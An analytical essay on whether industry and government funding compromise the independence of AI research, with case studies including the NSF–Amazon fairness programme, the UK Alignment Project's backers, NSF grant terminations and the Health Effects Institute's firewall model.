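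These were small sums for both partners. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* put NSF's share at about $3.3 million a year, compared with the $868 million the agency requested for AI in 2021. But the programme mattered a great deal to researchers studying fairness. Bill Howe of the University of Washington told the Seattle Times that it was the first to focus explicitly on the subject.

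Amazon had a direct interest in this research. Earlier in 2019, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Rekognition, the company's face analysis software, was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's products at identifying the gender of female or darker-skinned faces. Amazon disputed their methods and said they had not tested its latest version.

The call for proposals, published by NSF (2019), set out Amazon's role in unusual detail.

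| Stage | What Amazon could do or receive | Limits on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Learn how many proposals and organisations had applied and how many proposals fell into each rating category; learn the winners' names and NSF budgets afterwards | Could not take part in the review, observe it or see proposals |
| Payment | Fund each winning team through its own contract or gift, and manage that agreement at its own discretion | Had to tell teams how the money was split |
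| Research | Advise teams that agreed to it, host student interns, and offer software and computing; require reports, calls, meetings or site visits | Could not direct the research or make teams use its products; teams were told to share nothing confidential |
| Results | Use any resulting invention without paying royalties, and license it to others | Teams had to publish all results promptly, though they could hold back data and software describing an invention until they had filed for a patent |

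These terms protected the choice of projects well. The Seattle Times reported a concern that Amazon would gain insight into the researchers and institutions that applied, but under the call it would learn only how many applied. Amazon also had no right to review papers before publication. However, researchers depended on the company for part of their budget, and the call included no terms on what would happen if Amazon were unhappy with a project. Those terms would be in Amazon's separate agreement with each team.

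The licensing terms also suited Amazon. Teams had to release their code under permissive licences, which let a company build it into a closed commercial product. The call ruled out the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. The terms did not favour Amazon in particular, because permissive licences make research easier for everyone to use, including its competitors.

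### Who chose the theme

Amazon had more opportunity to influence the theme of its joint programme with NSF on fairness in AI than the selection of projects. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF says the two organisations "struck up a conversation" about funding a programme together. They then issued the call for proposals under both logos. In it, they asked for "computational research", expected every project leader to have expertise in computer science, and said the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems".

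A programme with these terms will tend to produce ways of making AI fairer, and is less likely to produce research on whether a police force or an employer should use AI at all. A lawyer or sociologist could join a team but would have had trouble leading one. Research that gave people good reasons to reject a product would fit poorly with the aim of broader acceptance, although the call did invite work on detecting bias in systems already in use.

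Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected to the partnership in a commentary in *Nature*. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), he saw it as one of several attempts by technology companies to shape the debate on AI ethics. He also mentioned Facebook's investment in an ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich. Benkler wanted public money to fund organisations working to make AI fair, and governments to demand that companies put data in protected databases, where publicly funded researchers could use them without depending on the companies' goodwill.

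NSF replied that Amazon would play no part in selecting projects and that the results would be open to everyone. It added that partnerships give university researchers practical problems to work on and help results reach the market. This was a good answer to the fear that Amazon would pick the winners, but it did not address the possibility that the company had already influenced the topics researchers would compete to study.

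Amazon's involvement could also have affected who applied. Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, told the Seattle Times that some researchers might stay away to avoid a conflict of interest. NSF and Amazon intended to fund every winning project jointly, so applicants could not count on receiving only public money. Researchers who planned to audit Amazon's products had the most reason to stay away. This self-selection, which is similar to industrial selection, could have left the programme with little research critical of the company even if the reviewers were completely fair.

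*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) made the strongest accusation, describing the joint grant as part of a "capture and neutralize strategy" after the criticism of Rekognition. The timing is suggestive, but NSF says only that the conversation began more than a year before the first grants, so it could have begun before or after the dispute over Rekognition. Even if Amazon wanted to improve its reputation, that would not show that it had changed the programme.

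Nobody has shown capture here by Carpenter and Moss's test. The programme may have favoured Amazon's interests, but computer scientists at NSF might have written a similar call without the company. Comparing the projects with the programme's stated purpose is of limited use, because Amazon helped to issue the call that stated it. It would be better to compare them with the 21 exploratory grants on AI and society that NSF had made from 2018, which Brookings describes as a precursor. If those grants funded work on much broader questions, someone would still have to find out why the questions had narrowed.

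### What the researchers published

The programme did fund research that was critical of technology. One project, described by Brookings, asked people which kind of fairness they would want in an algorithm used for bail decisions. Respondents slightly preferred an algorithm that wrongly kept people in jail at the same rate in two racial groups to one that was equally accurate for both. COMPAS, a well-known commercial risk assessment tool, was equally accurate overall across racial groups but produced more false positives for Black defendants.

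Another project studied how ordinary users can find bias that professional auditors miss. An NSF database lists seven papers under what appears to be its award number. One used interviews with 20 YouTube creators about the platform's decisions to stop them earning advertising money. The creators believed that the algorithm stereotyped videos about vulnerable groups, for example as unsafe for children. Another paper used interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies. They often had to attach their fairness work to existing requirements, such as privacy assessments, because they lacked resources of their own.

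None of the seven abstracts mentions an Amazon product, while YouTube belongs to Google, an Amazon competitor. This does not show that the researchers avoided studying their sponsor, because it is only one of 34 awards and the full papers may discuss Amazon. The researchers were also developing methods that anyone could use to study Amazon.

In the final round, many teams proposed to build better systems. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* describes projects on fairer face recognition, more reliable machine translation for patients and job applicants, and clearer explanations of risk scores in juvenile courts. A team at the University of Illinois received $500,000 to develop tests of whether speech recognition works for people with regional accents or severe disabilities, and methods for training it to do so. Amazon, which sells speech recognition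 through its Alexa assistant, could use this work to improve the product, and outsiders could use the tests to find where it fails.

Public funders elsewhere have paid for research directly about Alexa. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), a study of fairness in smart-speaker shopping, acknowledges funding from the European Research Council and the Max Planck Society. That does not show that the joint programme would have rejected such a study. Checking would require the unsuccessful proposals, which NSF keeps confidential, and even those would leave out researchers who never applied.

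In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) examine gaps of this kind that ties to industry may produce in the research presented at a leading conference on fairness in AI. They use "capture" more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do. A gap could result from a company's influence, but also from a lack of data or from what researchers find interesting.

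The amount Amazon paid for each project is also harder to find than it should be. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the award budgets in the agency's public list include only the agency's share. An analyst who added them up would therefore miss Amazon's money. Researchers had to acknowledge both funders in their papers, as *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) does, so a reader would learn that Amazon had contributed but not how much.

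### Data, realism and uptake

Defenders say such partnerships give researchers better data, more realistic problems and a better chance that somebody will use the results. All three matter for regulation. For example, a university team that has never seen how a company develops a product may propose a test that no engineer could carry out, and a regulator who adopted it would learn little.

Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said in Amazon Science's *3 questions about the Amazon–National Science Foundation collaboration on fairness in AI* that academics benefit from understanding the problems industry sees and from access to large datasets and cloud computing. NSF likewise argued that researchers who know more about how companies build and use AI can draw better conclusions about where it goes wrong.

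But under the 2019 call, Amazon "may provide" software, computing or other support, and it did not have to give anyone data. The partnership therefore guaranteed money but let Amazon decide whether to share what was most valuable, information about how its own systems work. If a team asked for records of how Alexa misunderstood its users, Amazon could refuse. Benkler's proposal for compulsory data sharing would have dealt with this problem, though it would have been harder to arrange.

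The argument about uptake has better support. Brookings gives the example of Sandra Wachter at the University of Oxford, who was delighted when Amazon's cloud business built a fairness measure that she and her co-authors had advocated into one of its services. Thousands of companies use Amazon's cloud, so this probably did more to spread the measure than another academic paper would have. But Oxford could not have applied to the joint programme, which was open only to American universities and non-profit organisations. Amazon seems to have adopted the measure because it was useful, without having to co-fund a programme first.

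Brookings found no reason to believe that the partnership had compromised NSF's independence. None of the grantees it contacted had concerns about the selection process, but grantees were not the people most likely to object to it. Brookings disclosed that both NSF and Amazon are among its donors.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more partners when it set up the Alignment Project, a fund for research on whether AI systems behave as people intend. AISI says the project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants, another £12 million and several new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

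OpenAI committed $7.5 million (roughly £5.5 million), the largest company contribution with a published value and about a fifth of the £27 million total. AWS provides cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also promised computing. The UK AI Security Institute lists its backers without giving an amount for each, so the companies' combined share is unclear.

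Official sources also describe the total in two ways. The February announcement gives £27 million as the total support for alignment research, while the project's home page at the UK AI Security Institute says that more than £27 million went to over 60 projects in the first round alone. Both could be true if the first round used up all the money. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the total was cash and how much was computing.

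AISI oversees the selection of projects, according to a summary by Particle News. The summary also reports OpenAI as saying that its money would not influence the choice and would only allow more of the approved teams to receive grants. The dates support this for the first round, because OpenAI joined publicly on the day AISI announced the winners and so had little opportunity to shape a call that had opened the previous summer. Anthropic and AWS, however, had been backers from the start.

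Two details are less reassuring. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, but the UK government's *The Alignment Project* says that "coalition partners may consider funding higher value projects". If a company decides for itself whether to fund a larger project, it has a say in selection that it would not have over an ordinary grant. Transformer also reports that the project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, as well as the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Even if the advisory board does not choose the projects, its members can affect which research seems promising.

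Advisers with no ties to the industry would be hard to find. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. A fund that excluded everyone with ties to such companies would lose many of the people who know how advanced models work. It could still bar advisers from decisions about projects that might help or harm their own companies.

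The theme benefits AI developers, who can use better methods of controlling their models. It also benefits the public, since a model that ignores its instructions may hurt people who never chose to use it, so the companies' benefit alone is not evidence of capture. The case for capture would be stronger if AISI had made room for this fund by dropping research that companies disliked, but there is no public evidence that it did.

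The money creates a different risk for AISI, which tests models made by some of the contributing companies. The institute already needed companies' permission to examine new models, and it now also relies on some of them for part of a research fund. A company unhappy with a test could decline to contribute to the next round of grants. So far, AISI does not appear to have become more lenient in return for the support. It has continued to publish unwelcome findings about models from two of its backers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

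### Donated computing in the United States

The National AI Research Resource, which NSF began to pilot with other federal agencies in January 2024, gives American researchers and students access to computing, data and AI models. Some of the computing comes from public supercomputers, and companies donate the rest. At the launch, the chip maker NVIDIA promised technology worth $30 million and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits.

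Companies could also decide what some of their gifts were for. OpenAI offered credits for research on safety, model evaluation and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered climate change researchers access to its Claude model. These are worthwhile subjects, but a donor that chooses the subject makes a decision that a research council would usually make, and researchers with other questions have to look elsewhere for support.

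In 2021, before the pilot began, two research institutes, AI Now and Data & Society, argued that a national resource built on commercial cloud services would entrench the large companies it was supposed to make researchers less dependent on. A doctoral student who learns to work on one company's cloud may keep using it after the free credits run out. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that company credits were associated with less use of open-weight models, which is consistent with this concern.

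The argument for accepting company donations is that many researchers would otherwise have no access at all. An organisation quoted by VentureBeat in 2019 warned that universities lacked the datasets, specialised computing and trained engineers that major technology companies had. Developers have since spent far more on computing. A university group that wants to study how a leading model gives medical advice cannot build a comparable model, so using a donated one is better than not doing the study.

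Both arguments can be right, because the benefit comes immediately and the dependence grows over time. The amount of computing the government buys for itself will largely determine how serious the dependence becomes. If public supercomputers are available, a researcher who loses a company's credits can continue with an open-weight model, but she cannot use that model to study flaws in the company's own product.

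Donations widen access, which is the resource's purpose. They also create a risk of influence, which would be greatest for research on the donors' own models. Nobody has produced evidence that a donor used its contribution to stop a study or change its results.

### Secrecy in the iBorderCtrl project

Between 2016 and 2019, the European Union paid about €4.5 million to a group of companies, universities and border authorities to develop automated checks on travellers, in a project called iBorderCtrl. European Dynamics, a technology company in Luxembourg, coordinated the work. In one part of the system, an animated border guard would question travellers through their webcams, and software would look for signs of lying in their faces. Many scientists doubt that anyone can detect lies this way.

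In 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician from the Pirate Party, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. He wanted to see the assessments of the technology's legality and ethics, and the agency's reasons for approving the project. The agency refused most of his request, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. Breyer, who was elected to the European Parliament soon afterwards, took the agency to court.

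Breyer won in part in December 2021, when the EU's General Court annulled some of the refusals. The agency had failed to deal with his request for the documents on the project's approval, and it had withheld passages about general legal and ethical questions that contained no commercial secrets. It had to reconsider and release more. But the court let the agency withhold information about the project's particular technology, including parts of the participants' own ethical and legal assessments. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in debating such technology, but thought the project's duty to publish its results would largely satisfy that interest. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

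Publishing results does not replace publishing an ethical assessment. The assessment might explain what could happen to a traveller who was wrongly accused, which a paper on the software's accuracy in a trial might leave out. The European AI & Society Fund describes the ethics review in the EU's research programmes as rigorous, but people outside the programme cannot check this if the documents stay secret.

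While Breyer was in court, EU legislators were deciding how the AI Act should regulate lie detectors at borders. They had a publicly funded trial of such a system to learn from, but part of the most relevant analysis was confidential. The final Act classified these systems as high-risk without banning them. The confidentiality is close to information capture in the wider sense used for AI, because the owners of the information could limit what others learned from it.

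The agency kept more secret than the law allowed, which favoured the project's participants at the public's expense. The participants also had a legitimate way to object to disclosure, because EU law requires an agency to consult outside authors before releasing their documents if it is unclear whether an exception applies. But it is harder to call this capture in the strict sense. Legislators wrote the protection for commercial interests, and an official who applied it too broadly may simply have been cautious. The courts ruled on what the agency had to disclose and did not find that a company had caused it to refuse.

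### Seats on the bodies that set themes

Companies may have the most influence before a programme exists. In September 2025 Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, appointed a task force of more than two dozen people to advise on a new national strategy, and gave them about a month. Their themes included research, adoption, commercialisation, public trust and infrastructure. Academics held most of the seats on research, while people from companies were more prominent on adoption and commercialisation. The industry members included Joelle Pineau, who had moved from Meta to the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

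Business people can tell a government which problems keep them from using AI, and it would be odd to write an industrial strategy without asking them. But a national strategy also affects what researchers study. Someone who sells AI to hospitals may sincerely see slow adoption as the main problem, while a nurses' union might want to know first whether the software makes mistakes. If the seller has a seat and the union can only answer a public consultation, the seller has a better chance of turning their question into a research theme. Civil society groups in Canada made similar complaints about the task force's membership and its short deadline.

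Benkler argued in 2019 that governments should strictly limit industry's place on policy panels. The EU's experience suggests that limiting companies' role would not be enough to bring in other groups. Companies were underrepresented in the EU programmes that Eticas studied for the European AI & Society Fund, but civil society organisations had no role in designing those programmes, and nothing encouraged them to apply for grants.

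On the available evidence, the Canadian task force does not meet the strict test of capture. The minister chose its members and could ignore their advice, and the strategy published in 2026 included promises of responsible governance as well as wide adoption. A researcher could test the charge further by comparing each member's recommendations with what the government had already planned and what it later funded. The charge would merit investigation if planned research on workers or patients was dropped after company members argued against it.

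## Can a government bend the research it pays for?

Governments also have a stake in what research on AI finds. They buy AI systems for tax offices, police forces and hospitals, and they want the industry to bring growth. Ministers also make promises that a study may contradict. A welfare ministry that has spent heavily on fraud-detection software has as much reason to dislike a study of the false accusations it produces as the company that sold it. Such conflicts of interest also arise beyond China's social experiments.

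Unlike a company, an elected government has a mandate to decide how to spend public money. A minister who moves funds from self-driving cars to AI in hospitals is doing what voters expect. Interference begins when a minister picks or rejects individual projects for the answers they are likely to give, presses researchers to change a finding, or stops them publishing it. Some cases fall in between, such as a call for research on "the benefits of AI in schools", which sets a theme but also partly settles what the research will find.

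### The Haldane principle

In Britain, the limit on government control over publicly funded research is usually called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, a politician who led an inquiry into the machinery of government in 1918. Under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, the principle is that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. The minister responsible must have regard to the principle when funding or directing UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), but can still set budgets and broad priorities.

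A minister who "has regard" to the principle must consider it but may then depart from it. The definition concerns the choice of proposals, so it does not cover a government ending a project halfway or delaying a report. It also does not cover studies that a ministry commissions or the AI Security Institute's own tests. Denmark's award to CAISA without a competition would fit the principle badly.

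### The grants that NSF ended

In April 2025 NSF began ending grants it had already awarded. It said these no longer matched its priorities, and gave as examples research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. The Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting body, put the total at 402 grants worth $233 million, Eos reported. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) described a spreadsheet that listed about 430, worth $328 million.

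The cuts continued for weeks. By September they came to more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, according to *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (Lakhani, 2025). *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (Grant Witness, 2026), from a project that tracks the cuts, put the lost funding at $693 million. The totals probably differ because some include a grant's full value and others only the unpaid money, and because courts have restored some grants.

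It is much harder to say how many of these grants concerned AI's effects. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* sorts 1,043 terminated grants by the part of NSF that awarded them. Science education accounted for 417 grants and more than half the money, the social sciences for 266 grants worth $78 million, and computer science for 85 worth $45 million. Any of the three could have funded a study of biased hiring software. *The New York Times* article *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reported that most of the cancelled projects involved DEI, while scores concerned online content. Neither source counts grants on algorithmic bias separately.

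Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder had an NSF grant to study how to teach people about AI. NSF ended it more than a year early without an official explanation, and Fiesler told Miller and Zimmer (2025) that she had thought it "totally safe". She suspected that the reason was the word "misinformation" in the project's summary, according to The Spokesman-Review, which ran the same article. Maddy Jalbert lost a two-year fellowship after eight months, while she was testing ways to counter false claims online. Other cancelled projects dealt with detecting deepfakes.

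Fiesler's guess is plausible, because NSF told a court that it had found grants to cut "through keyword searches and analytics". Many also came from an October 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, which listed 3,483 grants that he said promoted DEI or neo-Marxist ideas. Education Week (2025) reported that slightly more than half of the terminated grants were on that list. ProPublica found that many grants on the list had nothing to do with DEI. Some studies of plant biodiversity seemed to be included because they contained the word "diversity".

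This way of choosing would hurt research on algorithmic bias more than most computer science research, because people who study whether software treats groups equally tend to write about equity. It also affects researchers who kept their grants. One question on NSF's *Updates on priorities* page is whether there is a list of words to avoid. If applicants do reword their proposals, an analyst who searches for those words will find less research on bias than NSF funds.

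### The case for the cuts

NSF said it dropped misinformation research to protect freedom of speech. It would not support work on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' constitutional rights by promoting a "preferred narrative" on public questions, according to text quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The worry has some basis because a tool for spotting false posts can also help a platform or an official suppress lawful ones. But a government worried about censorship also has good reason to want some misinformation research, such as studies that test whether labels and removals work or whether they catch the wrong posts.

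On DEI, the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, argued that every new administration changes what it funds. President Biden had favoured grants that advanced racial equity and told agencies to end or restrict some grants carrying conditions from Trump's first term. NSF can fund only about one proposal in five, so it must judge which projects deserve public money. The petition also quoted the late Justice Antonin Scalia, who thought it "the very business of government to favor and disfavor points of view".

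NSF left some room for research on bias. In a statement that the New Jersey Institute of Technology passed on to its staff, NSF promised to keep supporting research on characteristics such as race and sex where these were "intrinsic to the research question" and the work aligned with its priorities. A study of whether face recognition misidentifies black women more often than white men should meet the first condition, but NSF decides whether it meets the second.

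### What the courts decided

Researchers sued, and the results have depended largely on which argument they used. One argument was that the agencies had acted arbitrarily by sending form letters that gave no reason specific to each project. In August 2025 the Supreme Court, ruling on similar cuts to health research, sent such claims towards the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. The next month, partly because of that ruling, Judge Jia Cobb in Washington refused to suspend NSF's cancellations. She also thought the constitutional claims were unlikely to succeed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, as ongoing.

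The other argument, free speech, has worked better so far. Six researchers at the University of California sued over terminated grants from NSF and two other agencies, and in June 2025 a judge ordered the agencies to restore the grants. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the part of that ruling that covered grants ended under the president's DEI orders. It held that a government may create a programme, define its purpose or close it, but may not punish disfavoured viewpoints within a programme that it keeps. The court rejected the government's argument that each grant was a separate "programme" it could stop funding, because the agencies had chosen which grants to end based on their perceived views, regardless of which programme had funded them.

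On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. It gave no reasons, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026), so the appeals court's ruling stands, but the justices have not endorsed it. The ruling is also provisional, because the appeals court decided only that the cuts *likely* broke the constitution. The researchers asked the trial court for a final judgment in July, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Key Orders and Filings* (2026). The government has replied that the constitution's protection of speech does not apply to grants awarded by competition.

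The ruling directly helps only University of California researchers, and the sum involved is unclear. The government said "tens of millions" of dollars remained unpaid on the NSF and humanities grants in the appeal when it ended them. CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) valued the grants that lower courts had ordered restored at roughly a billion dollars, which presumably covers more agencies and the grants' full value.

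Misinformation research is in a weaker legal position than research on DEI. The appeals court decided that DEI and environmental justice are viewpoints, not neutral topics. A study of how rumours spread may express no viewpoint, so the ruling might not protect it. NSF could also write its next call for proposals so that neither subject fits, or fund fewer projects, and researchers who never receive a grant have no termination to challenge in court. Ross (2026) noted in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that NSF rarely terminated grants outright any more but was awarding very few new ones. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not disclosed enough about foreign funding.

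Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is easier to apply here than to most companies, because the administration announced what it was doing and why. The dispute is over what counts as the public interest. Congress has set duties for NSF, which give critics a standard that the White House did not write. The trial judge thought the DEI cuts probably breached those duties, but the appeals court did not rule on that question.

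### "Gold standard" science

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), in May 2025. The order governs how agencies produce and use science, so it can affect a rule even when NSF had no role in the research. To meet its standard, science must be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, fairly peer reviewed and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. Agencies must also publish the data and computer models behind influential findings, with exceptions for matters such as national security and confidential business information.

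The order's main justification is that agencies had misled the public. It says, for example, that a teachers' union edited official guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic, and that a fisheries agency relied on a worst-case forecast for whales that the agency itself thought very likely wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* welcomed the order as a major change in national policy. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations, called the order's account of falling trust in scientists too simple, since trust had started to recover after the pandemic.

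Few scientists would object to the list of qualities, and a university team could learn a lot from an agency's published code. The enforcement provisions are more worrying. Each agency must put a senior appointee, usually a political one, in charge of deciding whether staff have broken the rules. Alleged violations can be settled only through that process unless a law provides otherwise. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to. The order also directs agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific opinions, but this may reassure those employees less if a political appointee hears the complaint.

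The order also tells agencies to undo changes made under the Biden administration's 2021 memorandum on evidence, which was partly meant to protect government scientists from political interference. Trump had already revoked the memorandum through an energy order he signed on his first day back in office. Until agencies write new scientific integrity policies, their policies from the end of his first term apply.

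Two of the new requirements could make AI harder to regulate. The first is that agencies should rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. Much of the evidence on severe AI risks consists of scenarios and stress tests, which could be treated as such assumptions. The second is reproducibility, which is a problem because nobody outside a company can repeat a study of a model that the company has withdrawn. Depending on whether they wanted to regulate, officials could use the order to exclude both kinds of evidence or argue that both were pertinent and the best available.

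### NIST's change of subject

The administration also changed what NIST should study about AI. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent its outside research partners a new agreement to replace one that had encouraged work on discrimination by race, sex, age or wealth. The new agreement dropped AI safety, responsibility and fairness from its list of skills and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that others had used security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

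In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. It also called for the new centre to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. Under the plan, NIST would still study bias, but would focus more on political bias than on discrimination.

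Most of this is a change of theme, which an elected government is entitled to make. Editing the framework is different because it removes recognised risks from advice that companies already follow. The change did not affect all of NIST's work, and the agency still publishes its face recognition error rates for different groups.

### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had founded it in 2023 with a promise to look at risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, but now said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. It continued to study the risks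 of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Kyle presented the change as a way to concentrate on the most serious risks and to protect the public from people who would use AI against them. That is a reasonable choice for a small institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the remit. The announcement came a few days after Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. This made some observers suspect that ministers wanted to please Washington, though the timing does not prove it.

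Kyle did not have to end anyone's grant to do this, and British researchers can still apply to UKRI's programmes for money to study bias. But they are unlikely to get the institute's access to unreleased models, so a bias that a company could have fixed before release may be found only afterwards. Under its new name, the institute has still done some research on AI and public debate, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

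### Denmark's gigafactory brief

State-funded researchers in Denmark have questioned a project the state was considering. The EU plans to support five AI "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, and Denmark has shown interest in hosting one. In June 2026 CAISA, the state-funded centre on AI in society, published a brief titled *En dansk gigafabrik til kunstig intelligens?* (Bro and Søgaard, 2026). It describes three possible designs: a "unicorn" that trains the most advanced models for a few large customers, a "workhorse" that runs existing models for many smaller ones, and a "centaur" in between. Bro and Søgaard thought the workhorse or the centaur might benefit more of Danish society, because demand for running models currently exceeds demand for training them.

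They also wrote that one gigafactory would raise Denmark's electricity use by an estimated 1.5%, and that the authorities should publish estimates of its effects on the climate and environment. The brief does not show how they reached the figure, but a rough calculation gives a similar one. If 100,000 chips ran all year at 700 watts each, about the maximum for the type in the brief, they would use 0.6 terawatt-hours. Denmark uses about 35 to 40 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase would be between 1.5% and 1.8%. Cooling would add to that, and idle chips would reduce it.

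The criticism of politicians is sharper in the university's press release than in the brief. In the University of Copenhagen's *AI gigafactories require political decisions* (2026), Bro said that nobody had made clear what a gigafactory was for or who should have access to it, so Denmark could not properly debate the consequences. The brief mostly lists what decision-makers should consider. Neither document opposes building a gigafactory.

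Even mild criticism from CAISA matters, because the Ministry for Digital Affairs provides part of its funding and a Danish minister had publicly called for a gigantic AI facility a year earlier. The centre could evidently publish awkward questions before the government had made up its mind. An outside researcher comments on every CAISA brief before publication, and the authors are responsible for the content.

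But one brief cannot show what CAISA's researchers decided not to study, or whether they softened anything. A call for debate is also much easier for a government to accept than a finding that one of its own systems has harmed people. CAISA's original grant lasts three years from 2025, so its staff will soon have to think about who might renew it, and they could become more careful even without pressure from ministers. A critical study of software that the ministry already uses, followed by a renewal of the grant, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

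## Which safeguards keep funded research independent?

CAISA's researchers depend on a ministry to renew their grant, and AISI's testers depend on companies for access to models. Funders and legislators chose these arrangements and could choose others. Regulators of cars and medicines have used some alternatives for decades, so there is evidence of how they work.

### Pooled money behind a firewall

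In the late 1970s, American vehicle makers had a new legal duty to test the health effects of their exhaust. Greenbaum (2022) writes in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that distrust between them and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led to "dueling, defensive science" that taught nobody much. In 1980 the vehicle makers and the EPA set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit body that Greenbaum later led, and they have shared its core costs ever since.

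The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without needing the sponsors' approval. One chooses projects by competition, and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes all results with the reviewers' commentary. Sponsors can suggest priorities for its five-year plans, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

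These rules stop a company from backing only the scientists whose methods suit it or burying a result. Sponsors still have some influence over research themes, and they can also withdraw their funding. Losing one of two dozen car makers would do little damage, but the EPA provides about half the core money, so a hostile administration could do a great deal of damage by withdrawing it.

The firewall may also make research less useful to the regulator. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early review by the US government's audit office, reported that EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work credible and objective. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, which suggests much of the rest was less relevant. GAO recommended more open dialogue between the EPA and the institute.

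### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known test began with a study it had not funded. Researchers at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that death rates were 26% higher in the city with the dirtiest air than in the one with the cleanest. In a larger study, which used American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 people, the difference between the most and least polluted cities was 17%.

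In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support the first national limits on fine particles. Car makers, power companies and other industries fought the limits. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) describes protesters in white lab coats, employed by an industry-backed group, who demanded that Harvard release its data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Its researchers also feared that opponents would search the data for anything to attack.

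As a compromise, Harvard and the American Cancer Society gave the Health Effects Institute access to the data and asked it to organise an independent check. A panel of experts chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. Interested parties advised on which questions to examine, but the panel oversaw the work and a separate group reviewed it. The team audited a sample of the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried other statistical methods.

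In July 2000, the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* reported differences in death rates of 28% and 18%, very close to the original 26% and 17%. The link between particles and deaths survived most of the further tests, but weakened when the team took account of sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or of similarities between neighbouring cities. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind could prove cause and effect.

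Supporters of the limits were delighted. The trade publication Truckinginfo covered the report under the headline *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. A hostile Fox News column, *The EPA's Secret Science*, complained that the report had appeared three years after the EPA finalised the rules. John Graham, a risk analyst then at Harvard, welcomed the decision to involve the institute, but 15 years later he still wanted the data made public.

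This is good evidence that the firewall protected the research from industry, because car makers helped to pay for the institute and opposed the limits. It is weaker evidence of independence from government, because the EPA wanted the studies confirmed. A finding that badly embarrassed the agency would be a better test of that independence.

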